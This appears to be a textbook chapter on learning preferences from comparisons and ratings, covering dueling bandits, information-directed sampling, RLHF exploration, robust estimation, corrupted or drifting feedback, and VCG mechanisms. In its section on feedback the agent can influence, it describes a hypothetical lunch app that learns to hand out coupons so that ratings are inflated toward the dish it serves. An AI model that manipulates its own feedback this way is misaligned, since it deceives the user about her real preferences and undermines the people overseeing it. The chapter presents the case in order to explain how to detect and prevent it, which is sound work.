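Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that a learner can often gain more by asking a less rational person. We can see when this is true by calculating how many answers it takes to measure the difference between curry and soup with a standard error of 0.02. For large samples, the number is 1/(0.02² · β² · p(1 − p)).

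| β | Chooses curry over soup | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 10,100 |
| 5 | 73% | 510 |
| 12 | 92% | 230 |
| 30 | 99.8% | 1,130 |

The best β is about 2.4 divided by the difference in utility, and a person with that β chooses wrongly about 8% of the time. The best β is 12 for curry against soup but 4.8 for curry against salad, so no one person is the best to ask about every comparison. However, if the app only has to learn which dish is better, the most reliable person is always the best to ask.

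Barnett and colleagues tested a learner that always asks whichever person's answer should reduce its error most. It had to learn how much cleanliness, vegan food and spiciness matter in a restaurant by asking 21 simulated people, whose rationality, β, ranged from 0 to 4. It did better than a learner that always asked the most rational person. At first it mostly asked people with a high β, whose answers quickly showed which of two restaurants was better. Later it asked less reliable people to find out how much better.

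The learner knew every person's β, and people's mistakes followed the model exactly, but real mistakes may not. Someone might answer one question in five at random because she isn't paying attention, and answer the rest perfectly. She would then choose curry over soup, soup over salad and curry over salad 90% of the time each. An app that assumes β = 5 would estimate all three differences as 0.44, which is impossible, since the first two should add up to the third. If the app asked only the first two questions, its estimates would show no inconsistency.

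### Asking about lotteries

A newcomer who never makes mistakes can settle the choice between a1 and a2 in one answer. The app can also learn how strong her preferences are by asking her about lotteries. In the textbook method, it offers her soup or a gamble between curry and salad, and after each answer it halves the remaining range for the probability of curry that would make her indifferent. Six answers place soup to within 0.01 on a scale where curry is 1 and salad is 0.

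In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) proved a similar result for an observer who can't ask questions. One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the harm of treating a healthy patient is c and the harm of missing a heart attack is 1 − c, the best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If the tests were always conclusive, doctors with different values of c would all make the same decisions, so an observer couldn't infer c from them. With inconclusive tests, c is the probability at which a doctor switches from not treating to treating.

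The observer needs on the order of 1/(d · ε) decisions to find c to within ε, where d measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a precision of 0.01 takes on the order of 100 decisions. Six well-chosen questions would give the same precision, but people may judge a hypothetical gamble differently from a real one, which is a reason to prefer real decisions. Under some conditions, the observer can find c even if the doctor ignores part of the evidence.

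Lotteries help less when the newcomer's answers are unreliable. At β = 5 she would choose a1 over a2 only 56% of the time, because their values differ by 0.05. The app would need about 175 answers to be 95% sure, compared with about 260 in total when it asked about the dishes. All of this assumes that she judges lotteries by expected utility, which many people in the Allais experiment did not do.

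### Dueling bandits

So far the app has only asked questions. In a *dueling bandit*, it also serves the dishes it asks about. Say the newcomer gets half a portion of each of two dishes every day and reports which one she preferred. Her utility is the average of the two dishes' utilities, but the app doesn't observe it. A lunch of curry and soup adds 0.1 to her regret, and a lunch of curry and salad adds 0.25. Two half portions of curry add no regret, but the app learns nothing from her choice between them.

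In *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014) show how to learn from comparisons with an ordinary bandit algorithm. They had search engines in mind, which can mix the results of two ranking methods and see which ones the user clicks. Their proofs assume that a person chooses i over j with probability (1 + u(i) − u(j))/2, a simpler model than Bradley–Terry. Under this model, the newcomer would choose curry over soup 60% of the time and over salad 75% of the time.

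Reducing the problem to an ordinary bandit, with each pair of dishes as an arm and a win for the first dish as the reward, works badly. The pair with the highest chance of a win is the best dish against the worst, so a good bandit algorithm would serve curry and salad almost every day and lose 0.25 each time. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) proves that this reduction always leads to regret proportional to T unless all the options are equally good.

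The algorithm Doubler avoids this by letting the bandit algorithm choose only one side.

1. Divide the rounds into periods, each twice as long as the one before.
2. In each round, draw the left-hand option at random from the list of right-hand options in the previous period. (In the first period, use any fixed option.)
3. Let a bandit algorithm choose the right-hand option. Give it a reward of 1 if the person prefers that option and 0 if she doesn't.
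4. At the end of the period, restart the bandit algorithm and replace the list.

The left-hand list doesn't change within a period, so the average reward for a right-hand option y is u(y)/2 plus a constant. The bandit algorithm is therefore solving an ordinary bandit problem with every gap cut in half. Its choices fill the next period's left-hand list, so as they improve, the left-hand side improves one period later.

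Restarting increases regret because the bandit algorithm has to learn afresh in each of about log₂ T periods. If the algorithm's regret is normally of order log T, as with UCB, Doubler's regret is of order (log T)². Over 1,000 lunches, the extra factor is about 7, ignoring constants. If the algorithm's regret grows like a power of T, such as √T, Doubler increases it only by a constant factor.

Ailon and colleagues remove the extra logarithm with a second algorithm, MultiSBM, for a finite list of options. It keeps a separate bandit algorithm for each possible left-hand option, and the right-hand option in one round becomes the left-hand option in the next. Over long horizons, its regret is comparable to UCB's with numerical rewards. A third method, Sparring, runs one bandit algorithm on each side and rewards whichever side wins. They couldn't prove a regret bound for it, because each side's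 rewards depend on what the other is learning. Yet it had the lowest regret in all 16 of their simulated settings, which included Bradley–Terry choices and preferences estimated from a working search engine.

No method can do much better than this, because any dueling algorithm can be converted into one that solves an ordinary bandit problem with at most twice the regret. The lower bounds from earlier sections therefore apply here, up to a constant. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) uses the same kind of reduction without assuming that utilities exist. It matches or improves the best earlier bounds for problems where one option beats each of the others more than half the time, even if the rest don't form a consistent ranking.

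### When a question uses up a round

In many settings, the agent has to choose between acting and asking. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) model this choice as a *hidden-utility bandit* in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*. In each round, the agent either pulls an arm or asks a teacher. If it pulls an arm, it sees which item comes out but not the utility it receives from that item. If it asks a teacher, it pays that teacher's fee and learns which of two random items the teacher prefers. The teachers share one utility function and answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, each with a different β.

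The agent knows the fees and every β. Unlike the newcomer's app, it does not know the outcome probabilities, so it has to learn what each arm produces as well as what the items are worth. It learns what the arms produce by pulling them and what the items are worth by asking, and neither action teaches it both.

If the app already knows the menu, we can work out when a question is worth missing a lunch for. Suppose the app knows that the newcomer ranks curry above soup and soup above salad. On a scale where curry is worth 1 and salad 0, soup's value s is equally likely to be anywhere in between. Order a3 is worth 0.8. Order a4 is worth 0.25 + 0.75s, which averages 0.625, and no other order can be the best. There is a 27% chance that s is above 0.733, in which case a4 is better than a3 by 0.1 on average. A reliable answer to "a3 or a4?" is therefore worth about 0.027 at each later lunch. If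 answering takes up her whole lunch break, and going without food is as bad as salad, she loses the 0.8 she would have got from a3. The question is worth asking if she has more than 30 lunches left.

Freedman and colleagues' main example has the same structure as the lunch menu. A program recommends conferences to a student who values application papers at 8, benchmark papers at 5 and theory papers at 1. One conference has 80% application and 20% theory papers and averages 6.6. Another has 20% application and 80% benchmark papers and averages 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, the student would still rank the three types in the same order, but the second conference would be better, by 5.2 to 5.0.

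The Active Teacher Selection method keeps a probability distribution over all the unknowns in a problem and plans ahead by simulating possible futures. In 25 runs on each of 20 problems, it earned more discounted reward than methods that explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 rounds and then stopped learning. It queried teachers less at the start but continued to query them occasionally. It also did much better when it could choose the teacher than when it got one at random.

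These comparisons make the method look better than it is. The three professors it could ask had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. At β = 0.01, a professor chooses a paper worth 8 over one worth 1 just 52% of the time, and the fixed schedules had to rely on this professor. Choosing a professor at random sends two-thirds of the questions to the two whose answers are close to coin flips. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the β = 0.01 professor's mistakes could reveal strength of preference, as Barnett and colleagues described, but measuring the difference between papers worth 8 and 5 with a standard error of 1 would take about 40,000 answers, and each run had 1,000 rounds.

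Another application of the framework was a simulated vaccine trial, where the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests with different prices and accuracies. An agent that vaccinated at random earned slightly more than Active Teacher Selection because it paid for no tests, but it never learned which vaccine worked best.

### Why the usual rules stop working

In *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) study a simpler problem of this kind, the *bandit alignment problem*, and prove that several standard approaches fail. Each of N arms produces a 1 with probability φ and otherwise a 0. For each arm, a person has a preference θ between 0 and 1. As in the hidden-utility bandit, both the outcome probabilities and the preferences are unknown. The reward is θ if the arm produces a 1 and 1 − θ if it produces a 0, so an arm is worth φθ + (1 − φ)(1 − θ) on average. The agent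 sees the 1 or 0 but never the reward. It can use a round to ask the person about an arm, which lowers its total reward by 1. The person answers "yes" with probability θ.

An agent that asks questions on a fixed schedule keeps adding to its losses for as long as it runs. If it asks one question every 100 rounds and loses at least one unit of reward each time, it loses at least 10,000 units over a million rounds, even if it learned everything useful in the first thousand.

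An agent that explores first and then commits may settle on the wrong arm, however long it explores, and then it loses the same amount on average in every later round. In simulations with 16 arms, regret still grew in proportion to the number of rounds after the agent had tried every arm and every question 500 times. The proof of this linear growth assumes that the exploration phase has a fixed length. An agent that knows the number of rounds in advance can explore longer when there are more rounds, as with explore-then-commit in ordinary bandits, and its regret should then grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

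Thompson sampling, which works well in ordinary bandits, chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. Asking a question reduces the agent's reward by 1, and no arm is worth less than 0, so asking is never the best action. The agent therefore never asks, never learns the person's preferences, and has regret that grows in proportion to T. UCB fails for the same reason. Both rules explore only by trying actions that might be best, which is enough when the agent learns an action's value by trying it, but here it has to ask.

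*Information-directed sampling* takes account of what an action teaches as well as what it costs. In each round, it chooses the probabilities of its actions so as to minimise

(expected regret in this round)² / (expected information gained),

where information is the expected reduction in uncertainty about all the unknown quantities. It never needs to mix more than two actions.

The app's question about a3 and a4 shows how this works. Let r be the expected regret of its favourite order, which teaches it nothing about her tastes, and c the expected regret of asking. If it asks with probability q, the ratio is ((1 − q) · r + q · c)² divided by q times the information in an answer. This is smallest when

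q = r/(c − r),

provided c is at least 2r. Here r is 0.027 and c is 0.827, so the app asks with probability 1/30 each day until she answers. If it were surer of its favourite, r would be smaller and it would ask less often. It never stops asking altogether while any doubt remains.

The rule doesn't use the horizon. The app would do better to ask on the first day if the newcomer is staying for 1,000 lunches, and not to ask at all if she is leaving after ten. Information-directed sampling is a compromise between the two. On average, the app loses about as much by waiting as it later loses by asking.

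For the bandit alignment problem, Jeon and Van Roy prove that the regret of information-directed sampling is at most

√(33 · ln(4T)) · A^(3/4) · T^(3/4),

where A is the number of actions, counting both arms and questions. This grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round falls to zero. But the bound is very loose. With 16 arms it drops below the worst possible regret only after about a billion rounds. In the simulations, regret grew roughly like √T, the same rate as for the best methods in ordinary bandits, and Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that this is the true rate.

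### Training AI models on human choices

Developers of language models use comparisons on a large scale in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The model writes two responses to a prompt and a person picks the better one. The developers fit a reward model to many such choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to the original.

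Most developers collect the choices in one fixed batch, so they explore first and then commit. Asghari and colleagues, whose method needed a tenth as many choices as the conventional one, compared four ways of collecting them. The first takes all its responses from the original model. The second retrains the model every 25,600 choices and collects the next batch from the new version. The third updates both the language model and the reward model after every 64 choices. The fourth does the same, but also tracks the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to select which responses to compare.

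Continuous updating made performance collapse after a while. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal. They project that a million choices collected with the fourth method would be as good as a billion collected with the first. This is a bold extrapolation, since their baseline used only 200,000 choices. Their simulated raters also followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which real people may not.

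An agent can identify what it is uncertain about and still ask questions that don't reduce that uncertainty. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse methods that favour responses whose advantage over some reference is uncertain, as UCB would. In their example, one response is worth 1 and two others are worth 0. If the early comparisons miss the good response, the method remains unsure how the other two compare with it. It therefore keeps producing those two and comparing them with each other, which does nothing to resolve the uncertainty. Similarly, the app could be unsure how soup and salad compare with curry, yet keep asking for comparisons between soup and salad.

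Li and Yan prove that this happens with probability at least 16% and can last for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the penalty for drifting gets weaker. With utilities between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.02, within the range that worked best for OpenAI's InstructGPT, it would last for more than 10²¹ rounds. Comparing every new response with one from the original model doesn't solve the problem either, because if the original responses are nearly all bad, the new one wins almost every time and the answers carry little information.

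Their own method compares a response from the current model with one from the previous version. Since both versions improve, the comparisons stay close enough to be informative. For a finite list of responses and a penalty weight of w, the method's regret is of order T^((w+1)/(w+2)), which is close to √T when w is small. This result is for a simplified model with no prompts, and they don't test it on a real language model.

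Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examines a related weakness in the many methods that calculate their exploration bonus from the current model's own responses. This bonus is unreliable when there are few comparisons, so training can steer the model away from unfamiliar responses before anyone has judged them properly. Adding a bonus for uncertain responses, based on past data, gave better results from the same amount of feedback on several benchmarks.

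Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, applied the same approach to a simulated robot arm that had to learn both how its movements affect the world and which results a judge prefers. It planned movements that looked either rewarding or informative, and asked the judge to compare pairs that combined high predicted reward with high uncertainty. On average, it learned from less experience than methods that didn't seek out uncertainty. It stopped exploring once it had asked all the questions it was allowed, as an agent should when it can't get any more answers.

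Thompson sampling becomes useful again if the agent can ask in every round without a penalty. In Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, the agent starts with a fixed set of old comparisons and can then collect a limited number of new ones. Before each new comparison, it draws two guesses from its current beliefs, each covering both the person's utilities and the effects of its actions. It works out the best policy for each guess, tries both policies, and asks which result the person prefers. If the policies differ, the answer helps show which guess is closer to the truth. The agent is judged only on its final policy, so it loses nothing by trying poor ones along the way.

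The old comparisons helped more when the agent knew how competent the rater was. Agnihotri and colleagues describe competence with two numbers. The first, β, measures how consistently the rater follows her own opinion, and the second measures how close that opinion is to the true utilities. Asking her again reduces the noise from inconsistent answers but not the bias from a mistaken opinion.

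## Ways the learning goes wrong and how to notice them

The newcomer can be consistently mistaken about her own lunches, and her learning can go wrong in other ways too.

### Bias

Suppose a charming waiter serves the soup, and the newcomer always rates it 0.3 too high. Her average for soup settles at 0.9, above curry's 0.8. If she follows a good bandit method, she will order soup more and more often, and in the long run her regret will grow by 0.2 per lunch.

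Less noisy ratings make this worse, because she settles on the wrong dish sooner. Curry now looks 0.1 worse than soup. By the Lai–Robbins formula, over 1,000 lunches she would eat about 345 curries before ruling curry out with high noise (σ = 0.5), but only about 14 with low noise (σ = 0.1). Ignoring salad, her regret is about 131 with high noise and 197 with low noise.

A bias does no harm in the long run if the best action still looks best. When she orders dishes by name, she can overrate soup by almost 0.2 and still end up with curry. Her choice between lotteries is more sensitive to bias, since overrating soup by 0.1 makes a4 look better than a3, which loses her 0.05 per lunch.

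She can't detect the problem from the soup ratings alone, because their average is steady and its standard error keeps shrinking. If the waiter and the counter both serve the same salad, she can expose the bias by comparing her ratings of the two. With high noise, she needs 50 salads from each to measure the difference with a standard error of 0.1, and these add 50 to her regret. The test reduces her total regret only if she has more than 250 lunches left afterwards. With low noise, two salads from each are enough.

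*The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud, 2022) studies learning from an evaluator who favours one known group of actions by a fixed, unknown amount. The evaluator still ranks the actions within each group correctly. To compare the groups, the agent must estimate the bias, and the actions that reveal it may be ones the agent already knows to be poor. A method that tries only actions that might be best can therefore have regret proportional to the number of rounds, T.

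Their algorithm samples poor actions when they reveal the bias, and stops when estimating the bias more precisely would add too much regret. Its worst-case regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, compared with √T for unbiased feedback. For some sets of actions, no method can do much better. The bias adds little regret if all the near-best actions are in one group.

### A few extreme signals

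Averages also mislead when a few errors are very large. Suppose the newcomer types her ratings into a form, and one time in a hundred she slips and enters a number 50 too high or too low. Over 99 ratings of a dish, she has a 63% chance of slipping at least once, and a single slip moves the average by about 0.5.

If she knows only that the variance is at most σ², the chance that an average of n ratings is off by u or more could be as high as σ²/(nu²). To bring this down to 1/T, she needs σ²T/u² ratings, compared with 2σ² ln(T)/u² for bell-curve noise. When T = 1,000, the first number is about 72 times the second. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021) notes that an algorithm which widens its confidence intervals accordingly ends up exploring at random.

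The *median of means* is a more robust estimate:

1. Split the ratings into equal blocks.
2. Calculate the average of each block.
3. Take the middle one of these averages.

With 99 ratings in nine blocks of 11, slips spoil the result only if they throw off at least five blocks in the same direction, which happens about once in 10,000 times. If the noise follows a bell curve, she needs about 50% more ratings than with a plain average.

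In *Bandits with heavy tail*, Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012) proved that a version of UCB with such an estimate has regret of the usual order, log T/Δ for each worse option, if the variance is finite and the agent knows a bound on it. If the variance is infinite but the average of |feedback|^(1+ε) is finite for some ε below 1, the factor 1/Δ becomes 1/Δ^(1/ε). No method can avoid this dependence on the gap Δ. With ε = 1/2 and Δ = 0.2, the factor rises from 5 to 25.

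She can recognise heavy tails by removing the most extreme rating and checking how far the average moves. If she has 99 ratings that follow a bell curve, the average moves by about a quarter of its standard error, but if one of the ratings is a slip, it moves by a full standard error.

No such sign appears if the extreme value hasn't occurred yet. A dish that gives her 0.3 on 999 days in 1,000 and 600 on the other day averages 0.9, more than curry does. But there is a 90% chance that her first 100 plates all give her 0.3.

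*Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti and Metelli, 2026) calculates how much extra regret a learner must accept to guard against this possibility without knowing how large rewards can be. If the variance is finite, and regret over T rounds grows like T^c on any fixed problem and has a worst-case guarantee that grows like T^d, then c + 2d must be at least 2. Setting the two exponents equal gives T^(2/3), while keeping the usual worst-case rate of √T would make c equal to 1, which means linear growth. Explore-then-commit with the median of means reaches this limit, up to logarithmic factors.

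*Visible Tails* (Do and Nguyen, 2026) gives a condition under which an algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret without knowing the tails, even if the variance is infinite. If we remove a rare set of rewards with total probability p, the average must fall by no more than a constant times √(p · v), where v measures the variance of the remaining rewards. Rare good days can therefore raise the average only if the ordinary days vary. The dish above fails this condition because its ordinary days are all identical, so v = 0. Only the best option has to meet the condition, but the agent has to supply the constants. Without them, no strategy achieves logarithmic regret on every such problem.

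Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier*, handle errors so extreme that they may have no average by taking the median of each small group of ratings and then averaging the medians. This makes sense for typing errors that are equally likely in either direction. It would be a mistake for the dish above, because the estimate would be close to 0.3 and would discard the one day that makes the dish worth ordering. The newcomer should therefore ask, before discarding an extreme rating, whether she recorded it wrongly or really enjoyed the lunch that much.

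### Corrupted feedback

Someone may also tamper with the feedback. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) introduced a model in which an adversary sees the agent's past choices and can alter the feedback. The *corruption level*, C, is the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any option's feedback in that round.

A small C can do lasting damage. Suppose the newcomer uses successive elimination with low noise over 1,000 lunches, and a prankster changes her first two curry ratings from 0.8 to 0. After two plates of each dish, curry averages 0 and soup averages 0.6. The rule drops any dish that trails by more than 0.53 at that point, so she never orders curry again. She loses 0.2 at almost every lunch, or nearly 200 in total, from a corruption of 1.6. UCB does no better, because after two ratings of 0, curry's bonus is 0.1 · √(ln t), which won't reach 0.6 until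 about e³⁶ lunches have passed.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, designed the algorithm BARBAR to limit such damage.

- It never drops an option for good. An option that looks worse by Δ gets a number of trials proportional to 1/Δ² in each period, so even the worst gets some.
- It uses only the previous period's ratings to estimate the gaps, and the periods grow longer, so the effect of early corruption fades.
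- It chooses at random within a period, so the adversary can't tell which rating the agent will see next and wastes some of the corruption.

With K options, its regret is the usual logarithmic amount plus a term of order KC. The factor K arises because an adversary can corrupt one period to make the next one longer, which adds trials of poor options. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, fix the length of each period in advance and give the spare trials to the option that looks best. This reduces the extra term to order C, which no method can improve on. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) reports regret of order log T + C for a different algorithm.

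These guarantees are of little use to the newcomer. With three dishes and the published constants, the first period lasts about 38,000 lunches in BARBAR and 9,400 in Hu and Chen's version, and she would order at random the whole time. She can still borrow the idea of going back to rejected dishes. With low noise, two more curries rated about 0.8 would show that something was wrong with the first two. Even if curry were worth 0, she would lose only 1.2 on the test compared with ordering soup.

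### A wrong outcome model

If the agent has the wrong probabilities, the damage depends on whether it sees the outcomes. For example, if the menu lists the chance of order a2 bringing curry as one in two, but the true chance is one in five, the order is actually worth 0.40.

With linear feedback, the newcomer sees only her ratings for each order. She knows from a6 that salad is worth 0.30, so she calculates that curry is worth 2 × 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.50, wrongly blaming the curry for all the extra salads. She therefore values a3 at only 0.46, settles on a1 and loses 0.10 at every lunch. Further ratings of a1, a2 and a6 only make her more certain of the wrong utilities.

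With outcome feedback, she rates the curry itself and learns that it is worth 0.80. She may still misjudge the orders, but her loss is limited. If each order's listed probabilities assign at most η of the probability to the wrong dishes, and the dishes' utilities span a range of w, her estimate of any order is off by at most wη. The order she chooses is then at most 2wη worse than the best. Her dishes' utilities span 0.5, so she loses at most η per lunch, and an error below 0.05 can't make her choose the wrong order.

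Outcome feedback also makes the mistake easy to find. If a2 has brought four curries in 20 orders, she should doubt the menu, because a true 50% chance would produce four or fewer only 0.6% of the time. If she has only ratings, she has to test a prediction, for instance that a3 is worth 0.46. After 30 orders of a3 with high noise, her average rating would typically be 0.70, with a standard error of 0.10. The test loses her nothing because a3 is the best order, although she expected it to lose her 0.14 per lunch.

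The remedy is to estimate the probabilities as well, which means learning up to twelve more numbers for this menu. A simpler precaution is to keep a separate average for every order and use it instead of the menu where the two clearly disagree. This matters most if the errors always favour the same order, since WIN-EXP performed well with random errors.

### Tastes that change

Suppose that after 500 curries worth 0.8 each, the newcomer tires of spicy food for good, and curry's value falls to 0.4. Her running average for curry stays above soup's 0.6 for another 500 curries, so she loses 100 in total value by not switching to soup. If she averages only her last 50 curries, she switches after about 25 and loses 5. But with high noise, the standard error of an average of 50 ratings never falls below 0.07, so she has to keep checking close comparisons.

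She can notice this change by comparing recent ratings with older ones. To notice a change in her taste for a dish she no longer orders, such as a growing taste for soup, she has to try it again. Ordering soup once every 20 lunches adds 10 to her regret over 1,000 lunches if her tastes stay the same.

When tastes change, the usual benchmark is *dynamic regret*, which compares the agent with whatever is best in each round. The *variation budget*, B, adds up the largest change in any option's utility from each round to the next. A simple remedy is to discard all ratings and start again every w rounds. Ignoring constants, learning n outcomes afresh costs σ√(nw) in each of the T/w periods, and out-of-date ratings cost wB in total. The two are equal when

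w = (σ√n · T/B)^(2/3).

For three dishes, 1,000 lunches and B = 0.4, this means restarting about every 170 lunches with high noise and every 60 with low noise. Total regret is then of order T^(2/3) instead of logarithmic.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Non-stationary Linear Bandits*, combine restarts with weights that depend on how noisy each rating is, and obtain lower regret when the total noise is small. Two of their algorithms need to know B. A third doesn't need B because it adds a second layer of learning, but this adds a term to the regret bound. Reducing noise can't remove all the regret caused by drift. For ordinary bandits, they cite a lower bound that contains a term of order √(BT) even when ratings are exact.

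Discarding old ratings is the wrong remedy if utility falls with repetition and then recovers. Suppose curry is worth 0.8 after a day without it but only 0.5 the day after she has eaten it, while soup is always worth 0.6. Alternating the two averages 0.7 a day, compared with 0.6 for soup every day and 0.5 for curry every day. A method that looks for a single best dish won't find the alternating pattern. If utility is changing this way, her ratings of a dish will depend on how long ago she last had it. As with the third curry in a week, she can treat "curry after curry" as a separate outcome, but she then has to plan ahead.

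### Feedback the agent can influence

An agent's choices may change the feedback without changing the utilities. Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025), in *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, give the example of a hiring committee whose members favour people like themselves. Everyone it hires joins the committee, so candidates from the groups it hires most look better and better to it, though their merit hasn't changed.

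In a simple version of the model, the average feedback on an option is its true value multiplied by its share of past choices. If the newcomer rated her lunches this way and had eaten soup 70% of the time, she would rate soup at 0.42 (0.6 × 0.7) and curry at 0.24 (0.8 × 0.3). With only these two dishes, curry looks better only if it makes up more than 3/7 of her lunches. An early run of soups can therefore lock in a preference for soup, even though curry has the higher true value.

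Faw and colleagues prove that UCB's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds on a problem of this kind. They also simulated two options worth 0.4 and 0.6 over 20,000 rounds. When the worse option had a large head start, UCB and two other standard algorithms usually chose it more than half the time. This sometimes happened even when the better option had the head start.

The remedy is to try all the remaining options equally often, which keeps their shares, and therefore the distortions, nearly equal. Faw and colleagues show that successive elimination in this form has logarithmic regret over long enough horizons, even if the agent doesn't know how the feedback depends on the shares. However, with K options in the simple version, equal shares shrink every gap by a factor of K, so detecting a gap takes about K² times as many trials. An agent that knows the formula could divide each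 rating by the option's share, but this also magnifies the noise. For a dish with a 5% share, σ would rise from 0.5 to 10. Faw and colleagues prove that some extra regret is unavoidable even when the agent knows the formula exactly.

The problem is worse if the agent can act on the feedback directly. Suppose the newcomer's lunch app learns from her ratings and can attach a discount coupon to any request for a rating. Soup with a coupon gets 0.9 and curry without one gets 0.8, so the app learns to serve soup and hand out coupons. The app can bias the ratings by offering coupons, and a more capable learner will discover this sooner. Trying the options equally often doesn't help, because soup with a coupon gets the higher rating however often the app tries it.

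The sign is that her ratings rise while other evidence of her enjoyment doesn't. For instance, she might leave more of her soup, or choose curry when someone else asks her. The most direct remedy is to stop the app from controlling how ratings are collected, by using a fixed form at a fixed time and no coupons. If that isn't possible, someone can collect a few ratings in a way the app can't affect and use them to check the rest. These ratings take extra effort to collect and must stay out of the app's training, or it will learn to influence them too.

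### People with a stake in the result

People may have a reason to lie in their feedback when it helps decide something they share with others. Suppose the kitchen serves one dish to both the newcomer and a colleague, and chooses the dish with the higher total rating. She values curry at 0.8 and soup at 0.6, while he values curry at 0.5 and soup at 0.6. Curry has the higher total value, 1.3 to 1.2. But if he rates curry at 0 and soup at 1, the kitchen chooses soup, so he gains 0.1 per lunch and she loses 0.2.

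The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism* removes this incentive by charging each person for the loss their presence causes others. If the colleague's ratings change the dish from curry to soup, he pays the 0.2 that she loses, which is more than the 0.1 he gains. If both are honest, they get curry and he pays nothing. She pays the 0.1 he loses, because he would have had soup without her, but she is still better off than if they had soup and she paid nothing.

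The standard VCG mechanism requires everyone to state in advance how much they value each outcome. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) adapts it for people who can only report how much they liked an outcome afterwards. Its algorithm, VCG-Learn, runs over repeated rounds.

1. Give everyone each option at least once, free of charge, and collect their reports. This takes K rounds.
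2. For about (5/6) · K · √q rounds, where q counts the repetitions so far, choose the outcome with the highest optimistic estimate of total value.
3. In each of those rounds, charge everyone the estimated loss they cause to the others.

With two dishes for two people, K is 2, and the kitchen spends about 170 of the first 1,000 lunches on free trials.

The cautious setting learns only from the free trials. Whatever the others do, a person can gain at most on the order of K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) by lying over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the gain per round falls to zero as T grows. But for these two people with high noise, the bound stays above 1 per lunch, more than any lunch is worth, for about 7,500 lunches. The other setting learns from every report. It had lower regret in a simulation with ten people and one item, but it protects against lying only if the others behave consistently,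 and the possible gain from lying grows with the number of people.

Kandasamy and colleagues prove that, even when reports are honest, a measure combining regret over total value, the customers' regret and the seller's regret grows at least as fast as T^(2/3). The difficulty comes from setting prices. To charge the newcomer correctly, the kitchen must know how much her colleague would have enjoyed soup, so it has to keep serving soup after finding that curry is better.

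Ratings at the ends of the scale may be a sign that people are exaggerating to influence the menu, though some people have strong tastes. It is stronger evidence of exaggeration if someone's ratings become more moderate when he believes they won't affect the menu.

### Do trials reveal tastes or create them?

All these diagnoses assume that there is a true utility that the feedback can misrepresent, but it is disputed whether one exists before the first trial.

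One side argues that rewards are evidence about a person's values. People often say they thought they wanted something, tried it, and found that they didn't. We talk about mistaken beliefs the same way, which suggests that we have beliefs about our own values and correct them as evidence comes in.

On this view a person can also discount a reward that has another explanation. Suppose the newcomer thinks she is equally likely to like or dislike a new dish. When she is well, she gives a poor rating 10% of the time to a dish she likes and 90% of the time to one she dislikes. One day in ten she has a cold, and then she gives any dish a poor rating 90% of the time. After one poor rating, the probability that she dislikes the dish is 83%. If she then notices that she has a cold, the probability returns to 50%.

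The other side replies that someone disappointed by a dish has learned about the dish, not about her values. If she comes to love something she had never tasted, it may make no sense to ask whether she always liked it. And when an adult no longer cares about what mattered to her at fifteen, we would naturally say she has changed.

One objection to discounting rewards is that interference can be hard to distinguish from taste. The newcomer could say that the cold spoiled her rating, or that she likes the dish only when she is well. If a disgust she has had since childhood puts her off a dish, one person will call it interference and another will call it her taste, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle this.

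Defenders of the first view accept that the evidence may never fully determine a person's values. They compare values to the temperature in a statistical model of a gas, which is useful even though knowing every particle's speed would still leave it slightly uncertain. They also concede that people might reason as if they had fixed values without having any. This makes their view easier to defend, but the view then describes how people think about their values and doesn't establish that a trial uncovers values they already had.

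Two people with the same tastes who explore enough will end up with the same favourite, whatever order they try things in, provided that trying an outcome doesn't change its later utility. If trying it does change its utility, their favourites may differ. Suppose each plate of a dish raises the dish's utility by 0.03, until it has risen by 0.3 or reached 1. Someone who has eaten soup for ten days now values it at 0.9, and her first curry gives her only 0.8. After a few curries she would decide to stay with soup. But if she kept eating curry, she would have made up her losses by the eighth plate, and from then on each curry would be worth 1.

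If tastes form this way, short trials are misleading, and the agent should try promising outcomes for long enough to get used to them. Regret also needs a different benchmark, because the best option depends on what the agent has chosen before.

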